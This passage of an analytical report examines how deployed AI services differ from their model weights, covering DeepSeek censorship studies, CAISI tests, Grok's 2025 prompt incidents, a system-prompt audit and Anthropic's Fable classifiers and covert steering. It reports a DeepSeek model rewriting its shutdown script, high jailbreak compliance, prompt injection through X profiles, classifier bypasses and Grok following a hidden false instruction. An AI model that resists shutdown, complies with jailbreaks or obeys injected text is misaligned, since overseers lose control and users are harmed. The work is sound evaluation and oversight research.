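In an article, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed R1's refusals to criticise China's ruling party to a layer around the model. It said the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently. Naseh and colleagues concluded instead that DeepSeek had built the censorship into the model it distributed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also reported censorship in Chinese open-weight models. In December 2025 it called R1-0528, an updated R1, the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

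CSET does not identify the version of R1 or the questions behind its statement. Anyone who ran "R1" on an ordinary computer in early 2025 was almost certainly using a distilled version, as *Fortune* did. The distilled versions tested in *R1dacted* censored at most 0.3% of the questions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which a DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it responded that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

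Whether a distilled model inherits censorship depends on its training examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these, the model censored its answers to 82% of a separate set of Taiwan questions, and with thirty, 95.5%. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its own distilled models. Since those models censored so little, the examples probably included very few censored answers.

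How much censorship a study finds depends on its definition of censorship as much as on the model. R1 refused to answer in only 2.7% of the cases that *R1dacted* counts as censored, so someone looking only for refusals might have concluded that it was answering freely. CAISI measures the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. By this measure, R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both scored about 26% in Chinese, but Kimi scored only 7% in English. A model that refused every question would presumably score low because it would agree with no talking points. R1 could therefore refuse less often outside DeepSeek's service while CAISI still found plenty of propaganda in its answers.

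Different prompts can give opposite impressions of the same distilled model. The 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 censored 0.15% of the questions in *R1dacted*. But in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that it refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. They searched for forbidden topics and had the model write six requests about each. They counted a topic as refused if the model would not write or answer at least half of the requests. This method is better at finding refusals, while a fixed list of questions gives a rate for that list. Neither measures how often ordinary users would encounter censorship.

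Hosting can change the weights themselves. To save memory, a host may quantise a model, which means storing each number in its weights less precisely. Rager and colleagues compared two copies of Perplexity's retrained 70-billion-parameter model. The full-precision copy answered questions about ten groups of topics that the 8-bit copy refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision copy but was serving the 8-bit copy through its API. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Before the fix, an auditor who downloaded the full-precision weights would have missed refusals that Perplexity's customers were getting.

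The context probably played a part as well. In DeepSeek's app, a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square first produced an account of the massacre. In *R1dacted*, almost the same question produced an immediate refusal with no reasoning. The difference could be due to the system prompt, the wording, the model or chance.

CSET's statement seems true of the filter and of many distilled models, but wrong as a general description of R1. *R1dacted* does not say which machines ran the full model, which leaves some doubt about its results, but Perplexity's experience supports them. The company retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts to remove the censorship, and would hardly have needed to if running R1 on its own servers had been enough. Lin (2026) reviews this evidence in *Six misconceptions about large language models* and concludes that DeepSeek censors R1 partly through the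 weights and partly through filters on its servers.

### CAISI's tests on downloaded weights

The US government mostly tests DeepSeek's models by running the weights itself. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's September 2025 report, which compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. For V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. TechRepublic infers that the censorship is in the weights because they were run locally. The inference is reasonable, since a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot affect a copy running elsewhere, but running the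 models locally also meant that the test left out whatever those servers add.

CAISI described its method more fully in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the weights on cloud machines with Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, following DeepSeek's recommendations for the system prompt, temperature, context length, maximum answer length and amount of reasoning. To check its setup, it ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score. For tasks requiring tools, it used a ready-made harness, the ReAct agent in the testing toolkit Inspect, with a fixed budget for each task.

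CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas by DeepSeek's own figures it was level with models about two months old. The estimates differed mostly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different benchmarks. V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private test of translating programs between programming languages.

Testing the downloaded weights prevents DeepSeek from treating CAISI differently from other users, which the company could in principle do through its chatbot. CAISI can also repeat the test next year on exactly the same weights. The results matter most to people who run the model themselves or use it through a host other than DeepSeek. There are many of them, as downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

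The evaluation suggests that DeepSeek's own API should perform about as well as CAISI's copy if DeepSeek serves the published weights with its recommended settings and adds nothing that interferes. CAISI did not test whether those conditions hold, and outsiders can check even the first only by statistically comparing the API's outputs with the copy's. CAISI's copy also had no DeepSeek filter, app prompt, search results or user history. The evaluation of V4 Pro reports no test of political censorship, so it does not show how the weights or the chatbot would answer a question about Tiananmen.

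Reproducing a benchmark score is a good way to catch a faulty set-up, but it does not show that two copies behave alike in other respects. In the Taiwan experiment in *R1dacted*, which used the same benchmark, a tester who compared only the science scores would have missed the rise in censorship. The small Qwen model scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond after training without censored answers and 43.4% after training with thirty, while its censorship of Taiwan questions rose to 95.5%.

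Scores on agent tasks depend on the harness as well as the weights. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, harness and budget. V4 Pro's 74% on that test therefore applies to the weights in one such setup, and DeepSeek's customers might get better or worse results.

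In the 2025 report's security tests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique (wording meant to get round a model's training), compared with 8% for the American reference models. The weights of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are not public, so CAISI could test those two only through hosted services, which may include safeguards outside the model. Part of the gap could therefore come from comparing bare weights with a finished service. The figures are still a reason for caution for anyone who plans to run R1-0528 without adding safeguards.

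ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports a late-2026 test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, of whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. The model tried 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. An evaluator who had only the weights would have overstated this risk for users of the guarded service. The same evaluator would have understated political censorship, because DeepSeek's and Alibaba's filters block answers that their models can give.

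On 3 December 2026, about a week after that test, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. The company says it remains committed to open weights. But if it approves a model only for online use, outsiders will have no weights to compare with the service.

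## Grok in 2025: changes to prompts and retrieved posts

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can talk to it in an app, or tag its account on Musk's social network, X, and get a public reply. When Grok replies publicly, its context includes posts from the thread as well as xAI's instructions. Its behaviour changed abruptly several times in 2025, once overnight. xAI had not published the weights of the Grok versions involved, so outsiders could not compare the chatbot with its weights, as they could with DeepSeek's. Most of what they know about the causes therefore comes from xAI.

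### An unauthorised change in May

In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. The next day it seemed normal again and refused to discuss this and other conspiracy theories. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports xAI's explanation that an employee had bypassed the company's code review to modify the chatbot. xAI named neither the employee nor the exact change. The only public wording came from Grok's replies to users, which included supposed instructions to treat a "white genocide" in South Africa as fact and to bring this view into answers to unrelated questions. Chatbots sometimes make up such quotations, so the replies are weak evidence of the wording, though they fit what users saw.

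Something similar had happened in February, when users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

If xAI's account of May is right, the system prompt changed and the weights did not. An inspector of the weights would have found the same numbers before, during and after the episode, and a test with the usual prompt would have shown nothing odd. The quick recovery supports this account, because a company can delete an instruction in minutes but needs much longer to retrain a model. (It could also have switched back to an older set of weights.)

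The weights still determined how the model responded to the instruction. Another model might have refused to assert something false, but Grok followed the instruction and apparently disclosed it when users asked. An inspector could have measured both tendencies in advance by testing the model on a range of bad instructions, without guessing which one an employee would write.

xAI blamed the same change for a later reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. That is harder to accept on the public evidence, because the instruction that Grok repeated concerned only South Africa. The change may have contained more than Grok disclosed, or the reply may have had another cause.

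### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By the following Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game character, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, many of which later disappeared.

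PolitiFact records that at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, Grok described its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", which would mean the fault was in the weights. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI published a fuller statement late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of old instructions back into use. They ran for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model.

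To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It identified three lines in the prompt. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the response. The last was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

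On this account the instructions did their harm in combination with the posts. An invented example shows why that matters for testing. Suppose the model writes a hateful reply in 0.1% of ordinary threads, whether or not the old lines are in the context. In hateful threads it does so 1% of the time without the lines and 40% of the time with them. If 2% of threads are hateful, the overall rates are

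without the lines: 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1% ≈ 0.12%

with the lines: 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 0.90%

The reactivated instructions make hateful replies more than seven times as common. But a tester who had the weights and the instructions, and tried them only on ordinary threads, would find 0.1% of replies hateful with or without the instructions. To reproduce the failure, the tester would also have needed the kind of thread in which people were tagging Grok.

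xAI's account leaves some things open. Engadget notes that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. Earlier posts in those threads could still have supplied them, but nobody has published a count. Musk had also said shortly before that he planned to retrain Grok on facts he called "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", as The Decoder reported. If the update of early July included new weights, they may have reacted worse to the old lines than the previous weights would have.

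The ablations are evidence that this model behaved badly with the lines and better without them, but they don't establish that the lines would have had the same effect on any model. A better test would run both the earlier and the later weights, each with and without the old lines, on the same threads. Only xAI could run that test, and its statement includes no such comparison. Even if xAI is right that the trigger was outside the weights, the weights determined that a request to match a thread's tone led to praise of Hitler.

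### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, late on Wednesday 9 July, the Daily Herald reports. Two days later Willison (2025), in *Grok*, tested a rumour about it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The log of its reasoning showed a web search for Musk's stance and a search of X for Musk's own posts on the subject. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

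When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its own previously reported views, found 40 web pages and gave a different answer, "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches, ignored the request for a single word and produced a long answer with a table of arguments. These few runs show that the behaviour occurred, but are too few to show how often. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango.

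Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, though an instruction to consult him would have been the simplest explanation. The prompt included an instruction to search for sources representing all parties on controversial questions. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it used Musk's views as a guide when asked for its own.

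xAI's statement of 15 July gave much the same explanation. It also described a second problem. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, where it found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. Posts from the earlier failure had thus become source material for a new model. Removing the old instructions on 8 July could not prevent this, because the meme was on other people's pages.

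No xAI employee needed to change an instruction or a filter for Grok 4 to search for Musk's posts or to give its surname as "MechaHitler". Grok 4 combined new weights with a search tool, and the model's output determined when to search and what to search for. An inspector could have seen the query for Musk's posts by running the weights with the same prompt and a search tool, even one that didn't work, because the query is part of the model's output. The same inspector might have seen Grok 4 write a search for its own surname, but could not have predicted "MechaHitler" without the search results from that week.

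xAI's first remedy was to alter the context. Willison (2025) links to the changes. One new line required Grok's answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told it that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about its own identity, and that it should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later extended this with the words "even when asked", which suggests that the first wording had not been enough.

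In a prompt comment that The Decoder noticed on 13 July, a developer called the searches for Musk's views undesirable and added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". That amounts to an admission that the tendency came at least partly from the weights. Anyone who ran the same weights without the new prompt lines would presumably have seen the searches return.

### Borrowed text and borrowed weights in 2026

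In August 2026, users again exploited Grok's use of other people's text by putting inflammatory statements in their X profiles and getting Grok to repeat them, including a false accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) relies on Grok's own diagnosis of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read as data. The label may not fit, because a model that repeats a profile on request is doing what its user asked. Either way, the users needed to edit only their own profiles, and a copy of xAI's prompt would have looked the same before and after.

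Later that month, Grok gave nonsensical answers, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch. Nobody seems to have traced them to a prompt. After the July 2025 episodes, Grok also praised Musk extravagantly, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", PC Gamer reports. Both explanations are hard to assess without the contexts that produced the replies.

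The Grok name also no longer reliably shows which model produces an answer. According to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026), Musk announced in October 2026 that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's model and two other companies' image and music generators. An inspector who had only xAI's weights would be examining the wrong model for some of Grok Bot's answers.

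### Do published prompts match the ones in use?

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* notes that, of the major AI companies it checked, xAI and Anthropic were among the few that published their system prompts. xAI's repository holds templates for several products, including the chat assistant, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. Even an exact copy of a template leaves out the thread, the search results and the user's history.

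The July failure was an early test of this arrangement, and the repository was no help to anyone trying to understand what the bot was doing on 8 July. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and did not find it, although xAI said the line had been live for 16 hours. The company may have retired the old instructions before it began publishing in May, in which case the repository could have been a faithful copy of the prompt that xAI meant to use.

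xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment. The updates may since have lapsed. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page that tracks the repository, gives its age as one year and its last change as six months earlier. This is thin evidence, and a repository can also stand still because the prompts have not changed.

Asking the model to recite its prompt is an unreliable check. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version on a $300-a-month plan, reported that it would not show its prompt. This seemed to contradict Babuschkin, who had written that "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Willison later added that the display might have failed to show the tags in the prompt. When Heavy did produce a prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search, in which case a match with the published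 text would show only that the model could search.

Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of its page for that model, gives the core prompt of 9 June 2026 for Anthropic's website and mobile apps. The text lists six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may add to a conversation, for example when a classifier fires, but does not give their wording. One of them goes at the end of the user's message. Readers can therefore tell that the prompt is incomplete, and roughly where, which is more than they could learn from xAI's repository in July 2025. But the page is Anthropic's account of its own system, and readers cannot use it to confirm that a particular chat used this text.

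### AISPA's audit of 88 system prompts

Most companies don't publish their system prompts, so comparing prompts across products requires leaks. For *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected the system prompts of 88 commercial products from six GitHub repositories of leaked or disclosed prompts, and looked for instructions that protect users or work against them. Unlike most studies of prompt security, which treat the user as a possible attacker, their audit treats the company's instructions as a possible source of harm.

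The audit covers eight subjects:

- openness about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- respect for the user's choices
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness

The auditors divided each prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, and left out those that only make the product work. For example, they excluded an instruction to save a user's preferences but kept a clause forbidding the product to save sensitive information. They could score each remaining passage +1 or −1 on any subject it touched.

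Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the scores, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. All three experts had to agree on a negative score. This protects companies from unfair accusations, but probably makes the audit undercount bad instructions. The experts set aside 29 borderline passages, such as an instruction for a chatbot never to suggest ending the conversation.

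The final data contains 2,420 scores for 1,818 passages. Neither number matches the 3,249 instructions given in the abstract. Only 74 of the scores are negative, but they come from 34 of the 88 products. One prompt instructed the model never to admit to being an AI language model. Another instructed it to work the user's information into answers subtly, without explanation. All but one of the products had some protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight subjects.

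The researchers also followed the main chatbots of three companies through six versions each:

| Company | First and last version | Protective scores | Problematic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 | 26, rising to 81 | One isolated case |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 Thinking | 25, rising to 83 | One isolated case |
| xAI | Grok-1, Grok 4.2 | 5, rising to 21 | 4 in Grok-1, 6 in Grok-2, none in Grok 4, 2 in Grok 4.2 |

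These totals favour long prompts, because a company that writes three sentences about privacy scores more than a company that writes one good sentence. The average prompt in the collection grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 in 2025, which accounts for some of the rise in protective scores. Claude Opus 4.6's prompt was 102,000 characters long. An Anthropic model also generated the first round of scores in the audit, in which Anthropic ranked first, though people reviewed every proposed score.

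It is also uncertain how closely leaked prompts match live ones. Lin and colleagues looked for a second copy of each prompt in the other repositories and found one for 50 products. In 22 of those cases the two copies overlapped by more than 70%, and in eight they were nearly identical. The other pairs differed more, often because the copies were extracted on different dates or one omitted the tool definitions. Another repository's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt included those definitions and was 237,000 characters long. If two copies agree, it is unlikely that either was invented, but the company may no longer use the text. A collection like this would have included Grok's old instructions of July 2025 only if someone had extracted them during those 16 hours.

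### Written instructions as evidence of behaviour

Grok 4 is a difficult case for audits that examine only prompts. Lin and colleagues gave its prompt no negative scores, and the prompt instructed the model to consult all sides, yet the model searched for the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk. They may have scored a later version than the one Willison read in July 2025, but the earlier prompt contained nothing about Musk for an auditor to mark down.

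Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue more generally in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that a system prompt is evidence of what a developer intends, but the effect of an instruction depends on its phrasing and format, the length of the context, the other safeguards and the model. Readers share an understanding of phrases like "be truthful", whereas a model responds to patterns it learned in training. Even people disagree about whether "truth-seeking" requires an answer to cite sources, state its uncertainty or reject a false premise.

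They therefore warn regulators that approving a system based on its prompt certifies only what the company intends, and that a company can pass with well-written instructions that its model ignores. A company could also write the expected prompt while using fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to make the model behave differently. They want regulators to test outputs in the setting where people use the system, across languages and contexts, and to repeat the tests whenever the prompt changes.

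Lin and colleagues propose, among other things, that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors in confidence and receive a certificate if the text meets a standard. Confidential review would protect design secrets and make attacks harder, and it would catch an instruction to deny being an AI. But it would not have caught Grok 4's searches unless the auditors also ran the model. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) found only eight official documents that explicitly address system-level instructions. One of them, a draft guide from Singapore, proposes testing how a system prompt affects behaviour such as disclosing data.

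Publishing prompts is still useful. Neumann and colleagues accept that dated versions of a prompt, with the reasons for each change and the names of its approvers, help investigators work out when and why a company altered its instructions. Such a log would have helped in May 2025, when xAI disclosed neither the wording of the prompt change nor who wrote it. Access to the text also lets outsiders rule out some explanations. Willison could look for other reasons why Grok consulted Musk's views because its prompt didn't explicitly tell it to.

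Publishing a prompt can also expose a bad instruction before anyone has measured its effect. In January 2026, Grok was producing sexualised images of real women and children without their consent, by one estimate about 6,700 an hour. In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) pointed to a line in Grok's public prompt that said "teenage" or "girl" in an image request "does not necessarily imply underage". Salvaggio argued that this could lead the model to disregard warnings about child abuse material. That is plausible, but the article reports no test with the line removed. Even without a test, outsiders could ask xAI to justify the line because the prompt was public.

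Salvaggio also lists controls that can't be seen by reading a prompt. A service may rewrite a user's request before it reaches the image generator, or run a second program on the finished image. Grok already labelled some images as unsafe for work and made users click to see them. The same detector could have blocked those images instead, depending on a setting in xAI's software.

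## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one set of weights, two products

When Grok misbehaved, outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of whether the prompt or the weights caused it. Anthropic has published test results for one of its models that partly separate the effects of the two.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model as two products. It offered Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, both products use the same weights. Fable adds classifiers that stop the model from answering some requests, many of which then go to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

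Someone inspecting the weights file could not tell which product it came from. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement, in which selected biologists would use Fable without its biology and chemistry classifiers but with its cybersecurity classifiers still running.

The products differ most in computer security. In one test, Anthropic's models tried to write working attacks on flaws in Firefox 147. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A tester with the bare weights would find a rate near 88%, but Fable's users should get results much closer to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic did not publish cybersecurity scores for Fable because the classifiers fired throughout these tests. On ExploitBench, which covers attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a fair amount of work before they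 stopped it.

The classifiers can also fail. Within a few hours, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a way to make Fable answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. Tests of the bare weights are still useful because they show what someone who got past the classifiers could obtain.

### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable to break into a server. A probe screens the request, as it does all traffic. The probe is a small detector that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes between the context and the answer. If the probe flags the request, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the service uses both results to decide whether to block the request. The probe is not part of the weights file, but it is specific to one model. Anthropic trained a different probe on Opus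 4.8 when it put similar safeguards on that model for a public jailbreaking contest.

What the programmer sees next depends on how the request arrived:

| Route | Result of a flagged request |
|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus 4.8 answers, and the app tells the user so |
| API, default settings | The service blocks the request and returns a reason that software can read |
| API, automatic fallback switched on | A designated model answers, and the response records the switch |
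| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus 4.8 answers, the service records an event, and nobody outside Anthropic can change this setting |

Developers can also write their own code to retry a blocked request on another model. An auditor they hire can read that code, but not the classifiers that trigger it, which run on Anthropic's servers.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests, and it averages over users with very different rates. Fable initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have been switched to Opus much more often than the average user. In a test where another AI model tried to get Fable to help with misuse, requests fell back to Opus in over half of the conversations.

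Anthropic describes Fable's overall behaviour as "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8". Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, shows why the mixture is hard to predict. Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable switched to Opus partway through 20.9% of its trials. If those trials had been a random sample, and Opus had done as well on them as it did on the whole test, Fable would have scored about

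0.791 × 88% + 0.209 × 82.7% ≈ 86.9%

It scored 84.3%. The 2.6-point gap could be chance, but the tasks that trigger a security classifier may also be harder than the rest, or Opus may do worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work. An auditor who had both models' scores and the exact fallback rate would still have needed to run Fable itself.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for its tests of how the model behaves as an agent. It reported results only for Mythos 5, because Fable's results would mix the model's own responses with the effects of the classifiers. That is sensible for studying the model, but the scores do not describe what Fable's users get.

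### The same model with and without the app's prompt

Many of the card's safety results for Fable come in two columns, "API, without a system prompt" and "claude.ai", the address of Anthropic's chatbot. The card gives the same pair of results for older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, claude.ai | Sonnet 4.6, API | Sonnet 4.6, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
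| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 96.94% | 98.51% | 97.71% | 98.29% |
| Refusals of single benign requests | 0.01% | 0.49% | 0.40% | 0.91% |
| Appropriate conduct in conversations about suicide and self-harm | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Appropriate conduct in conversations testing child safety | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) | 92% (±3) | 85% (±4) |

The single requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. For the conversations, Anthropic's experts wrote a description of a user's character, aims and tactics, and a Claude model played that user over several turns. A conversation counted as appropriate only if the tested model behaved well throughout.

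Both of Fable's columns use the same weights. In the API column, the tester sent no system prompt, and Fable scored 58%. In the claude.ai column, the context began with a nearly final version of the app's system prompt, and Fable scored 96%. Anthropic credits the system prompt for the improvement. Fable's results also include its classifiers and the switch to Opus, but these probably contributed little to the difference. The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying of the model's abilities, and AI development, not self-harm. Mythos 5, tested without these safeguards or a system prompt, scored 54%, close to Fable's 58%.

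The margins are wide. If they are 95% confidence intervals, each of Fable's self-harm figures comes from only about 50 conversations, but chance is still unlikely to explain the gap between 58% and 96%.

The prompt also changed which model looked safer. In the self-harm conversations, Sonnet 4.6 did better than Fable without the prompt (though the margins overlap) and worse with it. The order changed in the same way on single harmful requests. Somebody choosing a model for a counselling service from the API column alone might pick the one that does worse in Anthropic's app.

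A system prompt does not always help. In the child safety conversations, Sonnet 4.6 did worse on claude.ai than through the API. For Fable, the prompt raised refusals of benign requests from about one in 10,000 to about one in 200. Anthropic publishes separate prompts for different models, so part of the difference between Fable and Sonnet may come from the prompts rather than from how the models respond to them.

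Anthropic's reviewers read the self-harm conversations to see what had gone wrong. The model suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, advice whose value clinicians dispute. It also told users they had conditions, such as depression, that they had not mentioned. Anthropic added instructions to the app's prompt, and both faults became less common. The instructions had less effect on a third fault, agreeing that self-harm was an effective way of coping, and Anthropic is considering changes to training to fix this.

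The prompt can also correct facts that have gone out of date since training. The US National Eating Disorders Association has closed its helpline. The claude.ai prompt directs people to a different organisation's helpline, but the model may still recommend the closed one when used through the API.

Developers normally write their own system prompts, so the API column does not predict results for other companies' products, which could do better or worse than 58%. The claude.ai column also leaves out parts of the app, such as memories built up over months of use. Anthropic calls its Fable results "a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026", because prompts and classifiers differ between interfaces and change on a different schedule from the models. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the June scores now describe an older model as well as an older set-up.

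### A safeguard that users would not have seen

The current system card lists AI development among the subjects on which Fable falls back to Opus. The card published on 9 June described this differently, and Anthropic replaced that text two days later. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

It concerned requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train a large language model across many machines, or designing chips for AI. Fable would answer these requests itself, but less well, and would not tell the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It named three methods as examples, so it is not clear which of them it used:

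- prompt modification
- steering vectors
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. For example, the service might add an instruction to give only general advice. An auditor with the weights and the modified prompt could reproduce the behaviour.

A steering vector changes the computation itself. A model processes its context in layers, each of which receives a long list of activations from the layer before and passes on a new list. The service adds a second list of the same length at a chosen layer:

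h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Every later layer works from the altered activations. A common way to find v is to run the model on two sets of examples, such as careful and careless code, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Anthropic also uses steering in research, for instance to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested.

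Suppose, for example, that the model can continue a program with either a correct line or a faulty one, and scores the correct line 2 points higher. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the correct line has a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 88%. If the steering vector removes the 2-point lead, the probability drops to 50%, even though the context and the weights file are unchanged.

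Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A widely used version, the low-rank adapter, works on the large tables of numbers that make up most of a model. For example, a table W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers. Its adapter consists of two thin tables, B (8,000 rows by 8 columns) and A (8 rows by 8,000 columns), which hold 128,000 numbers in total. Multiplying B by A gives a table as large as W, and the service computes with W + BA instead of W. Because the adapter is only 0.2% of the size of W, a server can keep it in memory and apply it to selected requests.

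The formula given earlier for a service's answers used p(y | c), which the weights fix. A service that uses steering vectors or adapters may instead draw its answers from an altered version, p_m(y | c), where m stands for the modification. The formula then becomes

P(y | x, u, t) = Σ_c Σ_m π(c, m | x, u, t) · p_m(y | c)

where π is now the probability that the service builds context c and also applies modification m, with "no modification" as one of the options.

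Such a modification removes the one firm limit that the weights could otherwise set on behaviour. Even if a model refused a type of request at least 95% of the time in every possible context, a service that added a steering vector or an adapter might refuse only 10% of the time. An auditor who had tested the stored weights in every context could still be wrong about the service. Watching the activations in a private copy would not help, because the operator makes the change on its own machines. The auditor would need the vectors and adapters themselves, and the rule for when the service applies them.

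Such alterations can also have side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused the deployed model's reasoning to fail repeatedly, with apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the unmodified model.

Outsiders would have found the safeguard very hard to detect, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake and a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about three affected ones. Weakened answers could still have been common for the organisations concerned. Assuming all the affected requests came from these organisations, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, and 1% if they sent 3%.

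### Objections and a quick reversal

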